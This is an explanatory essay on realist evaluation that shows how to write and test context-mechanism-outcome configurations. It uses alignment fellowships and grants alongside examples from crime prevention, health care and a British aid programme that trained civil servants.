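# Realist evaluation of research funding: contexts, mechanisms and outcomes in alignment fellowships, grants and agendas

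## What realist evaluation asks and when a research funder should use it

Realist evaluation explains the results of a social program by how people in different situations respond to what the program gives them. The British sociologists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set it out in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*. Evaluators now use it in health services, criminal justice, education and international development. Research funders can use it too, including those who fund AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

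Suppose two people join the same alignment fellowship, a fixed-term program that trains and supports researchers. They get the same stipend and meet the same mentor every week. A year later, one is an alignment researcher and the other is back at a software company. The stipend and the mentor can't explain the difference. Perhaps the first had wanted to change fields for years and lacked only the money, while the second joined out of curiosity, had a good job to go back to, and found research dull.

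A placement rate is not much help in deciding whom a fellowship should admit next year, because it doesn't show which fellows the program helped. MATS, a nonprofit that runs a large alignment fellowship, reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The program might have given every fellow the same 75% chance of working in the field. It might have changed nothing, if three quarters of the fellows were already on their way into the field. Or it might have helped people from outside machine learning a great deal and everyone else very little.

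Evaluators have met this problem in other training programs. Pawson and Tilley (2004), in *Realist Evaluation*, describe a study by Duguid of a higher-education course in Canadian prisons. Duguid compared the share of men who stayed out of prison afterward with the share that a standard formula predicted. One table covers men with serious convictions and broken homes who had dropped out of school. Those admitted between the ages of 16 and 21 did much better than predicted (69% against 43%), and those admitted at 36 or older did better still (89% against 47%). Men admitted between 22 and 30 did about as well as predicted, so the course had no visible effect on them. The formula already allowed for age, so the pattern isn't just a matter of older men committing fewer crimes. An average over the whole group would have shown a respectable gain and hidden these differences. Pawson and Tilley relay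 some hypotheses about the reasons, including that the course sheltered the youngest men from the culture of the prison wings before that culture drew them in.

### How a program causes a result

Evaluators usually show that a program caused something by comparing people who went through it with similar people who did not, and crediting the program with any difference. Realists call this view successionist causation, according to TASO's *Realist Evaluation*, a short guide for people who evaluate university access schemes. The evaluator infers the cause from what follows what, without observing it directly. Pawson and Tilley preferred generative causation, in which a program offers resources and people produce the result through how they reason about those resources and act. Their 1997 book summarizes this as "causal outcomes follow from mechanisms acting in contexts".

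Westhorp (2014) points out in *Realist Impact Evaluation* that a program can either let people act on reasoning they already had or change that reasoning. A stipend does the first for someone who has long wanted to do alignment research but couldn't afford to. A mentor does the second by convincing a doubtful engineer that the problems are worth a career. Each person counts once in the placement rate, but the one who only needed money might have managed without the mentor.

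The standard example of realist evaluation is closed-circuit television in car parks. A camera doesn't physically stop anyone from stealing a car, so *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV* (Tilley, 1993) begins by listing nine other ways cameras might reduce theft. For example, the footage might get thieves arrested, or fear of arrest might keep them away. Drivers might feel safer and use the car park more, which would bring in more potential witnesses. The warning signs might also remind drivers to lock their cars.

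Tilley then looked at schemes in six English towns and cities. At a station car park in Lewisham, in London, three fixed cameras fed a monitor that people watched only occasionally, and the tapes were too blurred to identify faces or number plates. The cameras had led to no arrests after eighteen months. Yet recorded car crimes fell from 24 between April and July 1990 to 6 in the same months of 1991, just after installation, so if the cameras caused the fall, they did not do it by catching thieves. In Hull, thefts of cars from one car park fell from 27 to 3 while use of the car park rose by less than a tenth, so extra witnesses can't explain much of that fall.

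That left Tilley with fear of arrest as the most promising explanation, though in Lewisham drivers might also have become more careful. *What's in a mechanism?* (Dalkin, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2015) treats it as settled that cameras cut crime, when they do, by persuading would-be offenders that detection has become more likely. That is a bit strong, because the Lewisham counts are small and Tilley had no figures for the wider area to compare them with. But the explanation can be checked, because if the effect depends on what thieves believe, it should fade as they learn how little the cameras can do. In Hartlepool, the car parks with cameras had a clear advantage in thefts from cars for nine months, after which thefts there began to rise again with the local trend. Tilley suggested that repeated, well-publicized bursts of effort might work better than one big upgrade. That advice would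 make little sense if the cameras worked by getting people arrested.

### The realist question and its terms

The full question in a realist evaluation is what works, for whom, in which respects, to what extent, in what contexts, and how. An evaluator of an alignment fellowship might distinguish physicists from software engineers ("for whom") and finding a job from doing good research ("in which respects"). "How" refers to what a fellow was thinking between the offer and the result.

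A *resource* is something a program gives people, such as money, time, a mentor, computing power or a credential. The *mechanism* is the response to that resource, in people's reasoning and behavior, that generates the outcome. (Some authors count the resource as part of the mechanism, and this disagreement begins to matter when one writes mechanisms down.) *Context* means the features of people, organizations or the wider field that determine whether and how strongly a mechanism operates. Pawson and Tilley warn against equating context with place, and they regard age, sex and class as rough indicators at best. An *outcome* is a change that the mechanism produces, intended or not.

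A context-mechanism-outcome *configuration* joins these into one statement that evidence could contradict. One hypothesis about the fellow who stayed is that when an applicant already wants to work on alignment but has no savings (context), a stipend (resource) makes the move look affordable, so the applicant quits the old job (mechanism) and becomes a researcher (outcome). For the fellow who left, the same stipend made it affordable to try the field and then leave.

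A configuration has to explain an *outcome pattern*, the way results differ across groups, places or times. Tilley found one at a leisure center near Wolverhampton, where one camera watched the car park during opening hours and pointed at the roof after closing. Before the camera was installed, 17 of the 22 car crimes with a known time took place before eight in the evening. Afterward, only 5 of 13 did. Thieves seem to have noticed which way the camera was facing. The numbers are small, and use of the center had dropped by 28%, but a general loss of customers would not obviously shift the remaining crime to later in the evening.

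A *program theory* is the account, stated or implied, of how and for whom a program is supposed to produce its results. *Realist evaluation*, a page in BetterEvaluation's online library of evaluation methods, says that a realist program theory must also specify the mechanisms and the features of context that activate or block them. A *middle-range theory*, a phrase from the sociologist Robert Merton, is general enough to apply to different programs and specific enough to test. Pawson's review of schemes that name and shame poor performers provides an example. In 1992 the British government published an index of the cars that were easiest to steal. Ford, which made six of the seven high-risk ranges, quickly improved its security. Pawson's explanation was that publicity works on an organization that has a reputation to protect and whose customers can easily buy from someone else. An evaluator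 can test that idea on hospital ratings, where patients can't switch so easily.

Many funders already have a logic model, a chain of boxes that runs from money to mentoring to papers to jobs. The chain shows the order in which things should happen, but not why a fellow would move from one box to the next, or which fellows would not. Dalkin and colleagues cite the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss, who distinguished a logic model, which is a theory of implementation, from a program theory, which deals with the responses that a program's activities produce.

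### Fellowships, grants and agendas

One form of alignment funding is the fellowship, which pays for a person's time for a few months, with supervision. The MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 lasts 12 weeks. MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. It also provides up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others. Over the program, a fellow on a technical track receives a stipend of about $19,000 and up to $48,000 for computing. By its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS had taken 446 fellows through the program in four years, with more than 100 mentors.

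Some fellowships are also for people much further along in their careers. Anthropic, the AI company, took applications until November 2026 for a residency of six weeks to six months, aimed at professors, technical founders and senior engineers. It pays at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000 and provides a mentor, a computing budget and time for self-study.

A grant is money for a person, project or organization. It may cover anything from a few months of one person's salary to an institute's running costs, and it need not come with a mentor or a cohort. Some fellowships come to resemble grants in practice. MATS extends the fellowships of more than 80% of its fellows by 6 to 12 months, with further funding and continued supervision.

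An agenda is a line of research that several people plan to pursue together, such as mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal parts to work out what the network is computing. Funders usually support an agenda indirectly, through salaries, fellowships and grants for the people who work on it. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) therefore uses fellowships to map the field, sorting the projects offered by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on where the next researchers should go.

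### When the method suits a funder

The Magenta Book, the British government's evaluation manual, has a *Supplementary Guide* on realist evaluation, updated in July 2025, that lists when to use the method. The list, adapted mostly from Westhorp, includes new programs and pilots, programs that seem to work without anyone knowing for whom or how, programs about to expand into new settings, and programs with mixed results. Alignment funding fits all of these descriptions. In autumn 2026 MATS opened new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations, and moved to three cohorts a year. Anthropic's residency offers established researchers a model the company developed for newer ones. Newcomers may respond mainly to the credential and the contacts, which professors presumably already have, so success with newcomers is weak evidence that the model will work for professors. MATS also has mixed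 results, since a quarter of its alumni work outside the field.

Some of the conditions that count against using realist evaluation are easy to rule out for alignment fellowships. One is that people already understand how, why and where the program works. Nobody appears to have published a realist evaluation of an alignment program, so any configuration for one is still a hypothesis. Another is that the route to the result doesn't matter, as with psychiatric drugs whose dose predicts the effect though the causal pathway remains unclear. That might be true of a contract to run one specified experiment, but hardly of an attempt to turn someone into a researcher. A third is that the program is simple and works the same way for everyone, which might be true of a travel reimbursement but isn't true of a fellowship.

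A lack of suitable outcome data is a more serious obstacle. Without outcomes there is nothing to explain, and Westhorp adds that the evaluator must be able to split the data by the groups and contexts in the theory, so published totals are not enough. Even the overall rate depends on the definition used. The summer 2026 call gave about 80% of alumni as working directly in AI safety or security, and the newer figure is 75%, but the wording and perhaps the set of alumni changed in between. A funder would need records of each fellow's later work alongside facts from the application, such as savings, earlier research and the job they left. If nobody kept these records, Westhorp's fallback is to interview people afterward about who gained and who did not, which is weaker because people reconstruct their reasons.

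The work also takes time and skill. TASO's guide estimates that gathering several sources of data on each case takes days rather than hours. At two or three days per case, one evaluator would need three or four months to cover thirty fellows. That effort seems reasonable for a program that spends tens of thousands of dollars per fellow, but excessive for a single small grant. The method can still work with small samples. A British ministry used it to evaluate a scheme to bring new firms into the electricity market, where the samples were too small for a randomized trial and officials could not control who took part.

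A funder is most likely to decide against realist evaluation when it wants to know only the average net effect, meaning what the program added beyond what would have happened anyway. Estimating that effect normally requires a comparison with people who did not take part, which most alignment programs lack. *RAMESES II reporting standards for realist evaluations* (Wong, Westhorp and colleagues, 2016) explains that realist evaluators instead compare groups and sites within a program. Pawson and Tilley admit that the approach is "chary" of stable net effects, and they suggest answering a policymaker who asks whether to fund X or Y by first checking whether the two are commensurable. A donor choosing between two fellowships this month will get little help from that, and would do better with even a rough estimate of how many additional researchers each one produces per dollar. Realist evaluation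 is more useful to a funder who plans to keep a fellowship going and has to decide whom to admit, or whether to spend the next $50,000 on stipends or mentors.

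## Writing a configuration: telling resources, context, mechanism and outcome apart

A funder choosing between stipends and mentors needs to know how fellows respond to each. Writing down that response is the hardest step in a realist evaluation, and the standard illustration of how to do it has two versions that contradict each other.

In Pawson and Tilley's gunpowder example, as Dalkin and colleagues retell it, someone puts a spark to the powder, and the powder's chemical composition is the mechanism that produces the explosion. Loose packing, damp, too little powder, a lack of oxygen or too brief a flame can each prevent it, and these conditions are the context. The British government's *Supplementary Guide* instead treats the spark as the mechanism. It calls the powder's composition an "inner potential" and leaves it out of the formula, in which a dry, confined space plus a spark equals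 an explosion.

A fellowship program adds resources, such as a stipend. An evaluator who treats the stipend as the mechanism will mainly check whether the money arrived on time and was enough to live on. If few fellows become researchers, the obvious advice is to pay more. If the mechanism lies in how fellows respond to the stipend, the evaluator has to study what they wanted, what they could already do, and what the money led them to decide. A larger stipend would only postpone the departure of a fellow who found research dull.

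The spark looks like a mistake, because the same guide defines a mechanism as a program's resources combined with people's response to them. A later example, from the electricity-market evaluation, follows that definition. Firms new to the energy market and interested in its main auction (context) saw that the scheme gave them a low-risk setting (resource) where they could take part and build up customers (response). This would bring more capacity into the main market later (outcome).

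Pawson and Tilley's version also has a complication, because gunpowder has the same composition whether or not anyone lights it. Its composition is therefore a capacity to respond rather than a response. If a mechanism is what people think and do once a program reaches them, the closest match is the burning. The spark is then the resource, the dryness and composition are context, and the explosion is the outcome.

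### Separating the resource from the response

Dalkin and colleagues met this problem while evaluating end-of-life care at 14 general practices in one part of the UK. Their solution was to split the mechanism in two and put the context in between:

M (resources) + C → M (reasoning) = O

A program introduces resources into an existing context. The combination changes how people reason, which changes their behavior and leads to the outcome. The resources and the change in reasoning are both part of the mechanism, so a configuration that records only one of them is incomplete.

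The practices kept registers of patients nearing the end of life so that staff could plan their care. All 14 registered fewer patients without cancer than with it, and the shortfall was especially noticeable among care home residents. The researchers wanted to explain this but couldn't decide whether the context was the unpredictable course of the patients' illnesses, care homes in general, or the difficulty of using the register for anyone without cancer.

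Applying the formula settled the question. The register was the resource, because the program had introduced it. The context was that older people with illnesses other than cancer decline unpredictably and may improve a good deal after a bad spell. This made staff anxious about using the register for these patients (reasoning), so they registered fewer of them (outcome). Care homes were not the context, because they are only a place where many such patients live. Nor was the register's difficulty, which arises only when the register is used with these patients and so combines the resource with the context.

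"Anxiety" is still a broad word for what the staff were thinking. They couldn't predict when a patient would decline, they worried about patients who seemed well but might worsen quickly, and they didn't want to overfill their registers. The last concern seems more like a judgment about workload than a fear of getting the prognosis wrong. Better guidance on prognosis might ease the fear but wouldn't reduce the workload, so there is a case for writing two configurations here.

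A mechanism can vary in strength, although evaluators often write that it "fires", as if it either went off or didn't, like gunpowder. Dalkin and colleagues found that the staff's anxiety was more like a lamp on a dimmer switch. It grew as a patient's illness progressed, and it was weaker in staff who had more experience with such illnesses. The evaluator can therefore also check for differences between staff. If anxiety keeps patients off the register, experienced staff should register more of them than newer colleagues in the same practice do. Similarly, if a stipend works by relieving money worries, it should matter a great deal to a fellow with one month's savings, less to one with six months' savings, and hardly at all to one with two years' savings. This hypothesis is easier to refute than "stipends help people who need money".

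### Why the formats differ

Not everyone uses Dalkin's format. The abbreviations in Fletcher (2026), an article in *Social Science & Medicine*, include CMO, CMMO (which splits the mechanism into resources and reasoning) and ICAMO (which adds the intervention and the actor).

The usual reason for adding the intervention is to separate what a program controls from what it doesn't. BetterEvaluation's page describes a British aid program that trained civil servants to use research evidence. Its evaluators wanted to separate the length of the training from the trainees' attitudes. Adding the actor helps when several kinds of people respond to the same program. A fellowship affects the fellow through its money and a hiring manager through its name on a résumé. If the configuration doesn't include the actor, the reader may not know whose mind changed.

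Unlike Dalkin and colleagues, some authors count the program as part of the context. *How do urban green spaces influence heat-related mortality in elderly?*, a realist synthesis, includes a program's resources, rules and components in the context. Two evaluators can therefore classify the same element differently, one as context and the other as mechanism, so anyone comparing their reports has to check what each put in each category. It makes sense for a funder to list the resource separately, because it is the part the funder can change.

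### From a loose claim to two rivals

The *Supplementary Guide* passes on practitioners' advice to write the whole configuration as one sentence without realist vocabulary, and then give it a short name. "If, then, because" is a useful form for the sentence. *Applying the Behavioural Science Approach to Realist Reviews and Evaluations (BARR/E)* (Atkins, Smith and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with running. If people live in a city, then pavements lead them to run regularly, because they believe a pavement is safer than a road full of traffic. In the country, people already feel safe on quiet roads, so a pavement makes no difference. The "because" clause explains why pavements have an effect in the city but not in the country.

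A fellowship's annual report might claim that the fellowship pays a stipend and people publish. This claim includes a resource and an outcome, but it leaves out the context (who the people are and what situation they are in) and the mechanism (why the stipend would lead them to publish).

The outcome is the easiest place to start. "The fellow submits a first-author alignment paper within a year of starting" is more precise than "people publish", which could mean that a fellow is the sixth author on a mentor's paper. An evaluator can count first-author submissions, and a fellow may not make one.

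The description of the resource also needs more detail. For example, the stipend might replace a salary for three months, whether or not the fellow produces anything. A prize for a finished paper would also provide money, but the fellow couldn't live on it while writing the paper.

Next comes the question of who would act differently because of that money. A likely candidate is someone with research skills and a promising idea whose full-time job leaves only the evenings for it. Given the stipend, that person might take leave from the job and work on the idea all day. The whole configuration then reads:

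*If people with research skills and a promising idea have full-time jobs, and a fellowship replaces their salary for three months, then more of them submit a first-author paper within a year, because they take leave and spend their working days on the idea.*

This hypothesis, which one might call "freed time", is plausible, but an evaluator still needs to consider other explanations, as a study of property marking in the *Supplementary Guide* shows. Marking household goods might cut burglary because buyers recognize stolen items, because police can convict whoever is holding them, because police can return them to their owners, or because burglars expect trouble and stay away. A researcher tried it in three fairly isolated villages, with heavy local publicity and a police visit to every house. Burglaries fell, and the evidence tended to favor deterrence. The researcher then suggested that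 the burglars might have been responding to a second resource the program supplied, the stickers in the windows, rather than to the marks on the goods.

A fellowship supplies several resources at once too. Along with the stipend comes an acceptance letter from people whose opinion the fellow respects. So a rival hypothesis, "endorsement", would be:

*If people with research skills and a promising idea doubt that alignment researchers would take it seriously, and a selective fellowship accepts them, then more of them submit a first-author paper within a year, because they take the acceptance as a sign that the idea is worth finishing.*

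The two hypotheses explain the same result but predict different outcome patterns:

| Fellow's situation before the program | If freed time is the mechanism | If endorsement is the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time job, doubts the idea | More papers | More papers |
| Full-time job, confident in the idea | More papers | Little change |
| Has research funding, doubts the idea | Little change | More papers |
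| Has research funding, confident in the idea | Little change | Little change |

The hypotheses make different predictions only in the two middle rows. Many career changers probably belong in the top row, where both hypotheses predict success, so even many successes among them would not favor either one. An evaluator would learn more from a few software engineers who never doubted their idea and a few doctoral students who did. If both groups publish more, both mechanisms may be at work.

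The answer affects how the budget should be spent. If fellows lack time, the money should go to people who would have to give up a salary to take part. If they lack endorsement, a doctoral student who already has funding might gain as much from an unpaid place as from a paid one, though endorsements would soon mean less if the fellowship gave them out too readily.

### A test for each slot

A fact is context only if it would be true without the program and affects how the person responds to the program. A fellow's savings can be context. Weekly meetings with a mentor and friendships made in the cohort are not, because the program supplied them. A fellow's shoe size isn't context either, because it doesn't affect the fellow's response.

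The evaluator has to apply this test as of the start of the configuration. A diagram in *Mechanisms, contexts and points of contention* shows how a mechanism can become context further along a causal chain. Suppose a mentor's praise in March convinces a fellow that she can do research. Her new confidence is a response to the fellowship, so it is part of the mechanism. In September she sees a research job advertised and decides to apply. In a configuration about the job advertisement, her confidence is context, since she would have had it whether or not the job existed.

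Something counts as a resource if the funder could decide to add it or take it away, as with stipends, mentors, desks and acceptance letters. "A supportive atmosphere" doesn't qualify as worded, because nobody can put it in a budget. The evaluator has to ask what the program did that people found supportive.

A mechanism should be something that could differ between two people who receive the same resource. Everyone in a cohort may get the same stipend, but one fellow may decide to resign from a job and another to keep it open. It also helps to write the mechanism in the first person. A fellow might say "I thought I could afford three months without pay, so I took leave" in an interview, but probably not "my capacity was strengthened".

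An outcome should be something that can fail to happen even when people respond as the configuration describes. For example, a fellow can take leave, work on an idea for three months and discover that it was wrong. If the mechanism cannot operate without producing the outcome, the two entries probably describe the same thing in different words.

A finished configuration should also show where the outcome is not expected. If it predicts success for everyone, its context makes no difference to the outcome. An explanation based on "freed time", for example, implies that people who already have research funding will gain little.

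### Common errors of wording

The tests catch most of the common mistakes, which also appear in published work. Lacouture, Breton and colleagues (2015), in *The concept of mechanism from a realist approach*, analyzed 49 documents that applied the realist approach to public health. A few treated the program's strategies or activities as mechanisms. The recurring mechanisms included "subjects empowerment" and "promoting mutual support", the second of which sounds like a staff activity.

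Evaluators may be tempted to put an activity in the mechanism slot because the result reads well. Mukumbang, Klingberg and Adhikari (2024), in *Balancing realist review outputs with the needs of policymakers and practitioners*, give the example of a health program that is progressing slowly in a highly corrupt system. Their mechanism is "addressing an interest" of a key policymaker, for instance with an incentive, and the outcome is that the program speeds up. But the incentive is a resource. The response is presumably that the policymaker sees a benefit in moving the program along. The policymaker might instead conclude that delay brings in incentives, and hold up the next program to get another. The paper's wording fits both responses, though the advice for each would be very different.

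A second error is to list what helped and what hindered. An evaluator of a fellowship might report that good mentors and ample computing power helped, while high rents and visa delays hindered. This may all be true, but it doesn't explain why anyone became a researcher. In *A realist diagnostic workshop*, Pawson and Manzano-Santaella (2012) name the failure to study contexts, mechanisms and outcomes *in configuration* as one of three common shortcomings in realist studies, alongside the lack of an explanatory focus and reliance on a single kind of data. They have some sympathy for the researchers responsible, since many journals allow only three or four thousand words.

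A list can still be a good place to start. Before planning their realist review, Atkins and colleagues had collected reasons why health professionals don't take patients off antidepressants they no longer need. Some see it as a low priority, some fear the professional consequences if a patient relapses, and some don't know where else to send people for help. Each reason partly shows how someone thinks. To turn the fear of professional consequences into a configuration, the evaluator has to add who feels it most, what a program could offer them, and what they would then do.

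"Empowered" has a different problem. If a program aims to get people to take charge of something, and the mechanism is that they felt empowered to take charge of it, the "because" clause repeats the "then" clause. "Built research capacity" does the same for a fellowship. The usual repair is to ask what the person came to believe. Perhaps a fellow stopped thinking that only people with doctorates could do alignment research after watching someone without one run a good experiment.

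Even careful evaluators sometimes put part of the outcome in the mechanism. The *Supplementary Guide* reproduces a configuration called "eye opener" from the civil-service training program. Where training is practical and people already want to use evidence, they see that it applies to their own work and put it into practice, which leads them to apply it in their work. Seeing that it applies to their work is a real mechanism, but "put it into practice" belongs with the outcome. Leaving it in the mechanism makes the link between the two look firmer than it is.

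### Borrowing names from behavioral science

In 2026, two papers proposed a more systematic way to define mechanisms precisely. *A framework for strengthening realist synthesis and evaluation by integrating behavioural science* (2026) appeared in the journal *Evaluation* in February, and the antidepressant protocol by Atkins and colleagues followed in July. The protocol says that two reviewers can classify the same finding differently. It recommends naming mechanisms from an existing list, the Theoretical Domains Framework, which condenses 33 theories of behavior change into 14 domains. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Barriers and Facilitators to Medication Adherence*, a study that uses this framework, lists all 14, including knowledge, skills, beliefs about capabilities, beliefs about consequences, professional role and identity, social influences, and emotion.

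Atkins and colleagues plan to draft theories from their own experience, match each to a domain, and write new theories for any domain that has none. Nine professionals will then vote on the theories. Those that everyone wants to prioritize will be tested, those with 60 to 99% support will be discussed, and the rest will be archived but can be restored if later evidence supports them. For each theory, the researchers choose the mechanism closest to the program. If people need knowledge before they can gain confidence, the mechanism is knowledge, because exercises to build confidence would fail without that knowledge.

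Going through the empty domains seems the most useful part for a funder. Someone drafting theories about a fellowship will think of money and skills without help, but might not think of professional identity. Perhaps some fellows stay in the field because, after three months among alignment researchers, they have started introducing themselves as one. "Endorsement" combines two domains. A fellow might take an acceptance letter as evidence of their own ability (beliefs about capabilities) or as evidence that finishing the paper will lead somewhere (beliefs about consequences), and the two need different interview questions.

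The list doesn't remove the confusion it was meant to resolve. Its 14 domains are supposed to be mechanisms, but one of them is "environmental context and resources", which combines two of the other categories. Atkins and colleagues also divide context into fixed circumstances, such as living in a city, and "determinants" of the behavior, such as a pavement. If the program being evaluated built the pavement, Dalkin and colleagues would call it a resource. The protocol gives no figures on whether reviewers who use the framework agree more often, so for now it is better to treat the list as a prompt than as a standard. Because the list covers influences on behavior, it may help explain why someone applies for a job or finishes a paper, but it does little to explain why the paper's idea turned out to be right.

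### Do mechanisms lie in people or in structures?

Some realists think behavioral science gives an incomplete account because it looks for causes in individuals. The evaluation scholars Astbury and Leeuw, whom Dalkin and colleagues quote, define mechanisms as "underlying entities, processes, or structures", which can include causes that participants never think about. *The contributions of scientific realism and critical realism to realist evaluation* explains that critical realists, who follow the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, go further and look for mechanisms in people, in social structures, and in the interaction between the two.

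The nursing scholar Sam Porter has pressed this objection hardest. In *The uncritical realism of realist evaluation*, Porter (2015) argues that evaluators must clearly distinguish social structure from agency, meaning people's power to choose and act. Porter's *Evaluating Realist Evaluation* quotes Pawson and Tilley's remark that mechanisms concern "people's choices and the capacities they derive from group membership", and objects that this conflates agency with structure. Porter also finds that Pawson and Tilley sometimes treat context as a cause and sometimes as passive circumstances, and proposes the term "contextual mechanisms" as a reminder that contexts contain causes of their own.

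Suppose AI companies double their hiring of alignment researchers in the year after a cohort finishes. More fellows find jobs, even if the fellowship affected them no more than it affected the previous cohort. An evaluator who treats the job market as background, and interviews fellows only about their mentors and stipends, will probably credit the fellowship with the rise. In Porter's scheme, the hiring is a mechanism that the evaluator has to investigate separately.

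According to Porter, Pawson replied to these criticisms that the original model already gives contexts causal powers, that formulas encourage mechanical thinking, and that "no amount of conceptual musing" will help an evaluator understand a particular situation. Porter agrees about the formulas but argues that conceptual musing can help with that task, even if it can't replace it. According to Lacouture and colleagues, Pawson wrote in 2006 of powers that may lie in agents or in structures, which supports his reply. But by 2011 Pawson and colleagues were describing mechanisms as the reasoning and reactions of a program's subjects, so readers' confusion is understandable.

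Dalkin and colleagues give a more practical answer, that where to look depends on the scale of the change being explained. Structures matter most in explaining a large social change, while participants' reasoning matters most in explaining whether a fitness program made them healthier. That seems right for funders too. An evaluator can explain whether a stipend turned an engineer into a researcher mainly by looking at the engineer, provided the state of the job market is recorded as context. Explaining whether ten years of grants led universities to create posts in alignment mainly requires looking at institutions.

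Structure can also shape people's reasoning. BetterEvaluation's page describes a parenting course that affects mothers and fathers differently because social norms give them different ideas of their roles. Likewise, a physicist might turn down an alignment fellowship because everyone in the department regards leaving academia as failure. The decision is the physicist's own, but adding a university affiliation to the fellowship might change it even if a larger stipend did not.

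## Testing configurations with interviews and cases

An untested configuration is a guess about what people were thinking, and evaluators usually check it by asking them. They first have to decide which guesses are worth an hour-long interview and who knows enough to correct them.

Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE), a British aid program that trained civil servants, is a good case to follow from start to finish because its evaluators recorded their method in detail. The program promoted the use of research but did not pay for research itself. The UK's Department for International Development (DFID) spent £15.7 million on it between 2013 and 2017. Six organizations worked with governments in 12 countries in Africa and Asia, offering training, mentoring and policy discussions and helping officials build tools for finding and using evidence. The consultancy Itad evaluated the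 program in three rounds between 2014 and 2017. Its *Annexes for BCURE Evaluation* (2018) contain the configurations, the interview questions and a verdict on each theory.

### Drafting configurations and choosing which to test

The evaluators began with their own hunches about how training changes the way officials work. They used these to set the questions for a literature review, which produced 19 configurations. Punton and Vogel, two of the evaluators, explain in *Keeping it real* that using existing theories saves an evaluator from reinventing them and lets knowledge build up from one study to the next. But many of these theories came from research in North America, so each year the team took its latest theories to workshops with the people running the projects and asked whether these made sense locally.

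An evaluator can also start with practitioners. *The craft of interviewing in realist evaluation* (Manzano, 2016) recommends interviewing people who know the program well, such as middle managers, before its users. Before comparing organ donation in Spain and the UK, Manzano and Pawson held events with donation coordinators, who revealed how staff negotiated each step locally. In an alignment fellowship, these practitioners would be mentors and program managers who have watched several cohorts. They have unpublished knowledge of the program, but they also tend to believe in it.

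After the first round of interviews, the team reduced the 19 configurations to 15. It then dropped some, merged others and added new ones, which left 14 for the second round. By then, the budget was clearly too small to test them all. Interviews were meant to last about an hour, but busy officials often gave less time.

For the third round the team picked a subset, favoring long-term outcomes, gaps in the evidence and the questions that interested DFID. A funder that helps choose the questions is more likely to use the answers, but it can also leave some of its beliefs unexamined. In the last round the team didn't test whether discussion events build trust between officials and researchers, partly because DFID's steering committee was less interested in relationships between people and partly because such relationships had come to look more like context than like a result. A funder that can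 afford only one round should probably start with the configuration whose failure would change its next budget.

### Choosing cases and people

Itad could afford to study six of the 12 countries. A random draw might easily have missed the contrasts the theories were about, so the team sorted countries by how well conditions seemed to suit the program. Favorable countries had stable government, orderly institutions and some political openness. Challenging ones looked likely to cause difficulties, and typical ones were mixed. This follows the methodologist Robert Yin's idea that similar cases should give similar results, while a contrasting case should give a different result for a reason the theory predicts. If a project does just as well in a challenging country as in a favorable one, political stability is probably not part of the context that matters.

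The original selection was balanced, with India and South Africa as favorable cases, Bangladesh and Kenya as typical, and Sierra Leone and Zimbabwe as challenging. Activities in India stopped in 2016, and Pakistan, a challenging case, replaced it. For the last round, the team studied Bangladesh, Kenya, Pakistan and Zimbabwe in more depth, choosing them partly for access and for how much DFID had spent there. None of these was a favorable case, so the final round could not show the same theory succeeding in good conditions and failing in bad ones, although the evaluators still had earlier interviews from South Africa and a separate study of the South African government's own evaluation system.

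The same logic applies to choosing interviewees. The team compared junior staff with senior staff and one ministry with another. It also asked interviewees to name colleagues and managers who had not taken part, since project staff often didn't know who they were.

Researchers who use interviews commonly plan for 20 to 30. Manzano argues that this rule doesn't suit realist evaluation, because the evaluator is studying events rather than people and may find the decisive evidence in a document. Manzano's own study of fines for late hospital discharges followed only 14 patients, but it drew on 39 interviews, 73 observations and 93 other contacts, such as phone calls. Punton and Vogel report that the BCURE team interviewed 567 people over three years. The figure in the annexes is 528, and the difference of 39 equals the number of interviews in the separate South African study.

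Realist evaluators seldom report using theory to choose interviewees. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo (2022), in *Methods in realist evaluation*, reviewed 166 realist evaluations from academic journals. In 111 of them, the researchers chose interviewees deliberately, usually for their role or to get a variety of views, but they gave a theoretical reason in only six. Of the studies that used interviews, 32% included only people such as policymakers and staff, and 20% included only users.

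Manzano reports Pawson and Tilley's view that staff know more about mechanisms, because they have seen the program succeed and fail with many people, while participants know more about outcomes. This division is odd for a method that looks for mechanisms in participants' reasoning. For example, only a fellow knows what she concluded about herself, even if her mentor can see that she has become bolder.

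### The realist interview

In a realist interview, which Pawson described in 1996, the evaluator explains the theory to the informant, who learns it and then corrects it. Pawson and Tilley call this the teacher-learner cycle because the two people swap roles. Textbooks, by contrast, often advise interviewers to hide what they know. One manual for health researchers, which Manzano quotes, recommends playing the "amiable incompetent".

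In the study of hospital discharges, one theory was that pressure to free up beds sent patients into care homes too soon. The evaluator raised this with a nurse who arranged discharges, and asked about a man who had gone to a nursing home. The nurse said he could have managed at home with three or four care visits a day and another at night. But he had been in hospital for a long time and was scared of being alone, and some of his medical problems needed watching. The theory had left out the possibility that some patients go into care because they feel safer there. The nurse's account still needs checking with patients, because someone who arranges discharges has a reason to prefer the explanation that patients weren't rushed.

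Itad prepared a bank of questions in this style. Each began "One idea we have is", described a theory in everyday language, and asked whether things had worked at all like that here. If the informant said yes, the interviewer asked for examples and what had helped; if the informant said no, the interviewer asked why not. The team wrote a separate guide for each person and recorded which theories each had discussed, so that later interviews could fill the gaps.

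The questions below do something similar for the recipient of an alignment research grant. They draw on the two hypotheses from the last section, that a stipend works by freeing time and that acceptance works as an endorsement.

| Ordinary satisfaction question | Realist question | What the answer helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| How satisfied are you with the grant? | What would you have done that month if we had turned you down? | Whether the money freed any time |
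| Did the grant help your research? | One idea we have is that being chosen mattered more than the money, because it convinced people their idea was worth finishing. Was it like that for you, or not? | Endorsement |
| Was the amount sufficient? | Another grantee already had a salary and says the money changed nothing in her week. How was your situation different? | The context in which money matters |
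| Would you recommend us to a colleague? | Do you know anyone who got little out of the same grant? What was different about them? | Where the theory stops applying |

The satisfaction questions produce a score that a funder can track from year to year, but a grantee could give top marks to all four whether or not the money had changed anything.

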